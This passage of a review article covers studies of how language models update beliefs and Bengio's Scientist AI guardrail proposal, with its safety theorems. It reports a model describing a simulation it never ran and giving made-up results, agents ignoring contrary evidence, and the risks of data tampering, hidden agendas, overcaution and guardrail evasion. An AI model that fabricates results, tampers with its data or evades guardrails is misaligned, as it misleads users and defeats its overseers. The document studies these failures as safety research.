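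The pattern was the same in the full games. Without reasoning, all five models tested fell behind an ideal Bayesian agent in both games, and by the end they gave the true hypothesis at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal agent did. Reasoning closed much of this gap for the three models that supported it. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and in 20 Questions its probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic slips or answers cut short when the model ran out of room to reason. The models also wasted effort rechecking correct answers at great length.

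In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on each other in complicated ways and most measurements are noisy. The likelihood is then an integral that no formula solves. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out that it needed to simulate many random proteins and average the results. It had no means of running code, however, so it described a simulation that it had not run and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it made rough approximations instead. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. These are its posteriors in one example with four proteins:

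| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

The zeros in the fourth column are especially harmful, because no later evidence can raise them. Across all 40 runs of the hard version, Gemini with code performed as well as the ideal agent. Some models made the mistake of inventing a simulation, but Gemma 4 31B went straight to an approximation because it couldn't run code.

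Filbry and colleagues also compared the BED-LLM program with a reasoning model given a single prompt to do everything itself. With three recent models, the prompt did about as well as the program in 20 Questions.

These results concern the weighing of theories that have already been specified. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied the hypotheses, their priors and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, so a short program could have done the same work without a language model. In 20 Questions, the model proposed the animals itself, but the researchers judged its updates by its own likelihoods, so a model that was sure penguins can fly could still be judged perfectly consistent. The study is therefore strong evidence that a reasoning model with code can weigh fully specified theories, but only weak evidence that it can do the same for the vaguer hypotheses scientists usually start with.

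### The same 64 tosses in two forms

Researchers usually compare a model's current forecast with the Bayesian one. But two agents can give the same forecast and react very differently to new evidence. An agent that has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and an agent that has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses both forecast a 50% chance of heads, but the first should change its forecast much more after the next toss.

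*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) measured this difference in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed 64 coin tosses one by one, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. The order of the tosses carries no information, so both forms should lead to the same belief. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses would carry the same weight as the old evidence.

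The old evidence should count as 64 tosses whether it is given as a list or as totals. Across the nine models, it counted as 20 to 53 tosses when given as a list and as 9 to 151 when given as totals. If half of the old tosses were heads and 12 of 16 new tosses are heads, the estimated probability of heads should rise from 50% to 55%. It would rise to 65% if the old evidence counted as 9 tosses, and only to 52% if it counted as 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

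Reasoning helped here too. When models first wrote out the number of heads and tails, they gave the old evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. This matters for AI agents that replace long records with short summaries to save space, because a summary can preserve an agent's current estimate and still lead it to revise that estimate too little or too much when new evidence arrives.

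The way researchers ask for a probability also affects how much a model appears to learn from a list of results, so studies that ask differently can reach different conclusions. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next toss after a list of tosses, its probabilities followed the share of heads in the list with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it completely. When Li and colleagues instead asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, the slopes for the three smallest models were 0.32 or lower.

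### Does a small departure from Bayes' rule matter?

The older debate about whether language models are Bayesian was about whether they satisfy exact properties. One of these, the martingale property, is that an agent shouldn't expect its forecast to drift in a particular direction. For example, after eight successes in ten trials, the forecast under theory C is a 75% chance of another success. A success would raise the forecast to 77% and a failure would lower it to 69%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 75%.

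Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian reasoner's expected future probabilities to equal its current ones. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), they found that language models violate this property even on simple artificial data. The newer paper studied ordinary multiple-choice questions and found that a model's probabilities drift at first when it answers the same question repeatedly.

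Language models' forecasts also often depend on the order of independent trials, which a Bayesian's would not. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept both findings but measure how much such violations reduce accuracy. They gave two Qwen 2.5 models 256 observations with two possible outcomes and compared the next forecast with the Bayesian one. To avoid probabilities of zero, they mixed each model's forecast with a 1% share of one that gave every outcome equal probability. The extra log-loss was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively.

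Chlon and colleagues conclude that models can be close to Bayesian without being exactly so. The two studies are compatible, because one tests whether a property holds exactly and the other measures how much accuracy is lost when it doesn't. Whether the loss is small depends on the use. An extra 0.02 bits is the loss from forecasting 50% when the right probability is 58%. That would hardly affect a film recommendation, but it is a noticeable error for a model that has been given 256 observations and only has to count them. Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's forecasts over several orders of the same evidence never increases the expected log-loss, and lowers it if the forecasts differ.

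Findings also differ on whether larger models update better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models do, while Li and colleagues saw no improvement with size. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. The 2025 paper measured the correlation between a model's changes in belief and those that Bayes' rule implies. If a model made every change half as large as it should be, the correlation would still be perfect, but the error would show up in Li and colleagues' measure. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same kind of correlation in games and found that models start out roughly Bayesian but get worse as the interaction goes on.

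### When exact updating gives worse answers

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared the posteriors that language models gave with those calculated by Bayes' rule from the models' own priors and likelihoods. Some ways of asking produced nearly Bayesian updates, but with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often did better on the tasks than the exact calculation, which complicates the case for having models follow Bayes' rule.

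Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are misspecified, meaning that they describe the world wrongly. Suppose two reports of the same experiment each favour a theory by 5 to 1, and a model treats them as independent. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 25 to 1, although the evidence supports only 5 to 1. A cruder update that largely ignores the second report would come closer to the correct odds.

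This couldn't happen in ProteinWorld, because the researchers supplied correct likelihoods. That explains why better calculation led to better answers there but often didn't in the other study. A system that relies on a language model's own likelihoods has to check them against real outcomes, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Another approach is to train a model on examples of good updating. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which the user prefers. There are 624 possible users, few enough for an exact Bayesian program to keep a probability for each.

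After five rounds, the Bayesian program picked the right flight from new sets of flights 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Eight language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored between 37% and 58%, and most hardly improved after the first round. People who played the assistant scored 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further in two ways. Some copies learned from an assistant that always knew the right flight. Others learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds:

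| Model | Before this training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers. A plausible reason is that nobody can infer the right flight from one or two earlier choices, so a model trained on right answers has to imitate answers it lacks the information to work out. The program's guesses depend only on information the assistant has. The improvement also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online, for which Qiu and colleagues had no full Bayesian model to imitate.

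Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained simple classifiers to read the probabilities of the user's preferences from these models' internal activity. The probabilities they recovered were closer to the correct ones in the version of Gemma 2 trained on the Bayesian program's guesses than in the version trained on right answers. The first version agreed with the program's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second.

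The version trained on right answers also made poorer use of what it had learned, as its internal activity contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian-trained version's internal activity representing beliefs about the user, its recommendations improved but remained worse than that version's. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) found a similar gap in seven models without such training. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from accumulating evidence, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

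Qiu and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step produced no meaningful improvement in the flight game, whereas Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning made a large difference in ProteinWorld. The newer models are much better at reasoning, which may explain the different results, but the tasks may also explain them. ProteinWorld's prompt contained the whole probability model, while the flight assistant had to work out which preferences were possible and what each choice implied about them. Testing recent reasoning models on the flight game would help separate these two explanations.

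### Do AI scientists change their minds?

An AI scientist is an agent that plans analyses or experiments, runs them and interprets the results. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether such agents' conclusions follow the data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and edited the data files. One version kept the evidence for the right answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different answer.

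Agents using Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% without any data, so they evidently knew most of the answers already. With the reversed data, they switched to the answer the data supported in 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. In only 41% of runs, the agents answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed reversed evidence in 65% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 63%.

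In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but still named it as the gene that identifies a certain cell type, because it had ruled out the other options.

A Bayesian could defend some of these agents, because if thousands of earlier results support an answer, one contradictory file is more likely to contain an error than to overturn it. Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Reversals that looked biologically ordinary also fared only slightly better, at 67%. But the agents did not ignore the change completely. When asked whether the data supported their answer, they claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they had kept the old answer, compared with 84% of those where they had switched.

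Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough, and their knowledge of the genes had probably kept them from following the reversed evidence.

Other studies find the opposite fault. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on choosing a series of biochemical experiments. The models' beliefs changed more than the new data justified, and most of what they had believed at the start disappeared after the first results. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports an example in which a model had a strong prior in favour of a hypothesis but gave it a probability of only 0.51 after reading the evidence. An explicit Bayesian update combining the prior and the evidence gave 0.74.

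These results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and Li's questions have well-known answers that a model can recall word for word, while a model choosing new experiments has only a general expectation about what will work. Evidence may change a model's general expectations much more easily than the facts it remembers. If so, telling agents to trust the data more would help with one problem and make the other worse.

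The largest of these studies, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined agents' reasoning as well as their answers. It covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown substances, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. For a sample of runs, a language model labelled each step in the written reasoning with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. In a check of 25 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts in 95.7% of cases.

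| Pattern in the written reasoning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent obtained a result and didn't use it | 68% |
| Agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| Agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all the sampled runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, so the other 74% were not all refusals to revise a refuted hypothesis. Some tasks required only following a known procedure, and the rate of unused results was highest in these, at 82%. But it was still 60% in tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, which is harder to excuse. Written reasoning can also leave out changes that affected the final answer. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but Zhang and Li still found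 the problem in Claude Opus 5.5, which followed reversed evidence in 59% of runs.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that only changing how developers train the models can fix this. In their analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The surrounding software, which passes instructions and results to the model, accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two standard designs of this software, and neither required the agent to record how confident it was in each hypothesis.

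*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that makes an agent record how it updates its beliefs. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Under the protocol, the agent gave each hypothesis a probability when proposing it and revised that probability after each piece of evidence. This shows that software can make an agent record its updates, but not that the updates are the right size. The paper also leaves open whether the agent gave high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them or tested its favoured hypotheses too leniently.

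Two later proposals build the comparison of rival theories into the agent. *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps a population of competing causal models and chooses experiments that distinguish between them. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) has the agent label how each result bears on each hypothesis, then use the labels to update its probabilities. The agent in the second design still judges how far a result should move each probability, so it could make the same errors that Li and colleagues measured with coin tosses.

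## Cautious action and the Scientist AI proposal

An agent that has weighted its theories can average their predictions to make an ordinary forecast. But if an action could do serious harm, the average risk may look acceptable even though one plausible theory predicts a disaster.

### Averaging the risk or heeding the worst case

Suppose an AI system in a chemical plant proposes raising the pressure in a reactor. The plant blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing an explosion. The system has three theories of the reaction:

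| | Posterior | Chance of explosion | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Theory 2 | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Theory 3 | 5% | 60% | 3% |

A system that uses the weighted average of 3.6% goes ahead, while one that uses the most alarming theory's 60% stops.

If the posteriors are right, the average is the right measure of risk, because about 3.6% of proposals with these numbers would end in an explosion. An operator who finds that too high can lower the limit to 1%. But if the system had mistakenly given theory 3 a posterior of 0.5%, the average would have been 0.9%, and the action would have passed even the stricter limit. The highest forecast from any one theory would still have been 60%. However, a system that always acts on the highest forecast gives up many useful actions, and someone has to decide how improbable a theory must be before the system may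 ignore it.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from February 2024, Bengio proposes that an AI system should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the system can't overlook a harm that the true theory predicts. The system also handles doubts about what counts as harm by considering every plausible reading of its safety instructions, rather than relying on one that might contain a loophole.

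A realistic system has far too many theories to check one by one. If it drew theories at random according to their posteriors, it would draw theory 3 only once in 20 tries on average. Bengio suggests training a neural network to draw theories on the assumption that the action causes harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of drawing theory 3 is then 3/3.57, or 84%.

Bengio worries most about plausible theories that the network has never found, since drawing more theories from the same network won't reveal them. He would reduce this danger by letting the system read the scientific literature. A short reference can stand for a published theory, which gives that theory a short description and therefore a high prior. He hopes that any theories the system still misses would be ones that people have missed too.

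### Two bounds on the true risk

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues derive guarantees from this idea. They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can be wrong, but the most pessimistic expert's estimate of the probability of harm is never lower than the correct one.

Their Proposition 3.3 covers independent observations. The system picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted chance of harm, which is theory 3 in the example. The proposition guarantees that, from some observation onwards, the true risk is no higher than the risk the chosen theory predicts. By then the true theory has the highest posterior. If the system picks a different theory, that theory has a lower posterior but at least as high a product, so it must predict a higher risk.

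This bound can be useful well before the agent is sure of the truth. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 40% and predicts a 10% risk, while every other theory predicts none. The average risk is 4%, but the system uses 10%. However, nobody can tell when the guarantee starts to apply. If theory 3 is true but an unlucky run of data has cut its posterior to 0.5%, the product of its posterior and its predicted risk is 0.3%. The system then picks theory 2 and reports a risk of 2% when the true risk is 60%.

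Proposition 4.5 also covers observations that depend on each other or on the agent's earlier actions. It uses a set of plausible theories. The system ranks its theories from most to least probable and includes each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. For the three theories in the example, these fractions are 100%, 26% and 5%. If α is 10%, the set leaves out theory 3 and the highest predicted risk is 2%. Lowering α to 1% adds theory 3 and raises the highest predicted risk to 60%.

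The proposition requires α to be lower than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action the system ever considers is no higher than the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set. This is because, with the same probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α and the true theory stays in the set.

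The set also helps with faulty records. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records it make the same predictions until the recording first fails. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until then. If tampering with the records is harm under the true theory, the system can refuse the first action that would tamper with them.

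### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. There were 10 arms, and the agent knew which of ten features each arm had. A hidden list determined which features added a point to the payout, which also included random noise. The agent gave each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists the same prior probability and updated these probabilities after every payout.

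If a payout was too high, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set this threshold at the average payout to be expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, and each guardrail, a rule for blocking arms that seemed too risky, ran for 10,000 episodes. It blocked an arm if the estimated chance of an explosion was above a chosen limit. The guardrails differed in how they estimated that chance:

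| Estimate of the risk | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the true theory, which a real agent wouldn't know | almost none with strict limits, many with a limit of 10% | generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over all theories | none with strict limits, many with looser ones | generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | few | low, because it blocked almost everything |
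| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | many | higher, until early explosions reduced it |
| Proposition 3.3 | few | low |

With intermediate values of α, the rule from Proposition 4.5 performed much like averaging and was sometimes worse on both measures. The rule from Proposition 3.3 had no guarantee here because the observations weren't independent.

Even knowing the risks perfectly didn't help when the limit was loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per step.

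Each theory's prior was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.005%. For any α above about 0.1%, the proposition provides no guarantee. In a separate test without blocking, the rule overestimated the risk more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the rule usually underestimated that risk if α was large.

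The experiment clearly shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but not how such a guardrail would perform in a realistic setting, because the agent could calculate exact posteriors and the true theory was always on its list.

### When almost every action looks dangerous

A realistic theory of the world would have a much lower prior than one in 1,024. If priors are based on description length, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

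This makes it nearly impossible to rule out alarming theories. Suppose a theory agrees with the true one about everything observed so far, but predicts that some untried action will cause a catastrophe. If this exception takes 100 bits to write down, the theory has about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of the true one. That is still far larger than α, so the theory belongs to the set and blocks the action. No evidence can lower its relative weight until someone tries that action or another for which the two theories predict different outcomes. Similar theories exist for nearly every untried action, so the agent refuses almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

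The problem is smaller if the guarantee only has to hold from the day the system enters service. The posterior on that day then replaces the prior. If earlier data have raised the true theory's posterior to 20%, an α just below 1% is enough for a 95% guarantee. But the designers don't know which theory is true, so they can't check that its posterior is that high.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a related "pessimistic" agent in 2020. It chooses the strategy with the best expected reward under whichever of its most plausible theories is worst for that strategy. It can also hand control to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while handing over control less and less often. With enough pessimism, it is also unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Bengio and colleagues suggest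 a mentor as a remedy for overcaution, because a mentor who safely performs an action refutes the theories that predicted it would cause a catastrophe. This works only for actions the mentor is willing to try.

### The 2025 plan for Scientist AI

The guarantees assume that the system has an accurate posterior over its theories. Scientist AI is a plan to train neural networks to approximate one. Bengio and colleagues presented it in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. In their account, an agent must have intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only output probabilities.

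The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, each with probability proportional to its posterior. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct by averaging over the theories. It keeps no memory between questions, which makes pursuing a plan over time harder.

The world model and the inference machine are separate because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well requires a large neural network. A program can use the rules to generate any number of practice games. Similarly, the world model would generate artificial examples to train the inference machine, so the system might need much less real data than a language model.

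Scientist AI could help human researchers, or it could act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find ways around it. In the short term, they plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. In the long term, they plan to train a system from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people may also have picked up their goals.

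### The 2026 Predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues develop the inference machine into a Predictor for statements in ordinary language. Before training, a separate process labels each record as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, proofs and computed results count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim that someone made. For example, the data might record as fact that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025, without treating the claim itself as true.

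The truth of such a claim is a latent statement, which the Predictor has to infer because the data don't reveal it. A second network, the Explainer, generates latent statements that could help explain the record. These must include the claim itself but can include others, such as "The author was paid to write this." The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system can average over several sets of them to improve its answer.

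Suppose ten websites report that a chemical is safe. A website reports this 90% of the time if the chemical is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds that the chemical is safe by 4.5, so all ten multiply them by about 3.4 million. If all ten copied the same press release, together they multiply the odds by only 4.5. A Predictor that only learned to imitate text would continue the pattern and output that the chemical is safe. A Predictor with latent statements about whether the reports were copied and whether the chemical is safe can estimate how much evidence the ten reports provide.

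Forecasts can also influence the events they describe. Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 80%, but only a 5% chance if it publishes 5%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system that had a preference about the outcome could publish the one that made its preferred outcome more likely. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if each forecast were published. Separate code then chooses which forecast to publish, using rules that people can inspect.

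That code also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. The guardrail is much stricter about rare harms, because an increase from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while one from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04. It also uses the Predictor's average over theories, so for the reactor it would start from 3.6% rather than theory 3's 60%. It therefore lacks the protection that Proposition 4.5 offers against a posterior that gives the alarming theory too little weight.

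### What the 2026 safety theorem proves

An imperfect Predictor will make mistakes, and the theorem concerns the danger that its mistakes work together to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that at every stage of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

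They define R by sorting networks with random parameters into narrow bands of training loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the exact posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

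The theorem holds because the share of dangerous networks after training is at most C × R within each band, and therefore at most C × R over all the bands. It assumes that a finite C exists, and it is useful only if C × R is small, but nobody has measured C or R.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because harms such as escaping human control require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

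The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and it depends mostly on the assumption of independence. A network that doesn't recognise a certain kind of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one network in 1,000 had that blind spot, the chance would be about 10⁻³. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous networks may be much more common if the harmful mistakes follow directions in which a network can change with little effect on its loss.

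The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers are not allowed to choose between versions according to what happens after people use them. Training therefore does not directly favour a dangerous network over a harmless one with the same loss. This is good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained through rewards for its actions, but it does not give a value for C. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one band. A search that found none would be only weak evidence for the claim, because dangerous networks could be rare and still matter.

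### Does the posterior recognise the hazards?

The theorem measures harm by the exact posterior, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a Predictor that perfectly matches the posterior will miss it and still count as safe. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, seemed unusually safe as refrigerants for decades before chemists proposed in 1974 that they destroy ozone. An exact posterior based on 1930 data might have given that danger almost no weight. Bengio and colleagues write that whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

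They also argue that the Predictor will become accurate with enough data and computing power, which assumes that the set of theories contains a correct causal model of the world. They defend this assumption by allowing programs and statements of any length, but a real system can examine only a tiny fraction of these. Misspecified sets and theories nobody has thought of therefore remain problems, and they matter most when hazards are unfamiliar.

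Even a posterior that accounts for every hazard doesn't ensure safety, because many small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, its probability would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole series of answers as a further assumption, which someone would have to check for each use. They leave out misuse, harm from honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be wrong in a medical emergency.

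### Would an ensemble do just as well?

A sceptic could argue that the Bayesian part adds little. Engineers can already train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, and ordinary ensembles often predict better than Bayesian averages. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that adding a term that rewards variety to some standard training methods also encourages a system to cover several explanations.

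The reply is that an ensemble may miss the alarming explanation. If each training run has a 5% chance of arriving at theory 3, five networks will all miss it 77% of the time, and it takes 59 networks to have a 95% chance of finding it. A network trained to draw theories that predict harm could find it much faster. The share of training runs that arrive at an explanation also depends on the training method, so it may not reflect how well the evidence supports that explanation.

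These are advantages in principle, but the guarantees hold for exact posteriors, and a neural network only approximates these posteriors. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that a trained Predictor would detect dangers that a good ensemble misses. Someone could test this by hiding a rare but plausible hazard in a simulated world and giving both systems the same amount of compute.

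### Can a system learn causes without acting?

Bengio points out that even unlimited observations can be compatible with several causal models. If people who take a supplement are often ill, the supplement may be making them ill, or they may be taking it because they are ill. A system that only reads data can't always distinguish these cases, whereas an agent could run a trial.

A system can learn from trials that people have already run. When the data don't settle which of two explanations is right, it can keep both and suggest the trial that would best distinguish between them. In the 2025 plan, people carry out the experiments that Scientist AI proposes, and a guardrail screens out dangerous ones.

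Having people run the experiments answers the claim that learning about causes requires an AI agent, but it is slower, and companies may prefer agents that run thousands of experiments themselves. Bengio and colleagues would allow ordinary code around the Predictor to search databases or run simulations, as long as training doesn't reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A system that chooses experiments for their information gain might tamper with the source of the data if that is easier than learning about the world. The 2025 plan therefore excludes tampering from the experiments the system may propose.

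### Hidden knowledge and hidden agendas

A network might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting it to report such information eliciting latent knowledge. Separating facts from claims helps, because a user can ask whether a statement is true rather than what people would write about it. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words, and the final probability depends on the Predictor's estimates for those reasons. Training penalises explanations that don't fit together.

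Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network could hold knowledge that it can't express as statements. They argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors on questions about safety. Their theorem is meant to make such errors unlikely, so this argument depends on the same unmeasured numbers, C and R.

A related worry is that the theories could contain hostile agents, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and so lowers its prior. Xu's version of the argument avoids this penalty, because the program doesn't have to include the agenda. The 2026 paper adds that a posterior that gave weight to a hostile agent would predict more harm, so the guardrail would become stricter. This reply works if the agent is part of the world the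 theory describes, but it is less convincing for beings who control the theory's predictions, since they could make it predict no harm.

People could also deliberately turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen such questions, but they add that technical measures can't prevent misuse without laws and international agreements.

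### The state of the project

Much of the work takes place at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. The July 2026 paper acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Its public funders include NSERC, a Canadian research council, and ARIA, a British research agency.

The full Predictor is still a design. Bengio and colleagues say what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. They also leave open how to approximate the posterior efficiently and how to estimate the share of dangerous networks for a particular threat. Although the final system is supposed to learn from scratch, they suggest first fine-tuning an existing language model with the new data format and training objective. This could show whether the method makes a model's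 reasoning more accurate and its behaviour safer.
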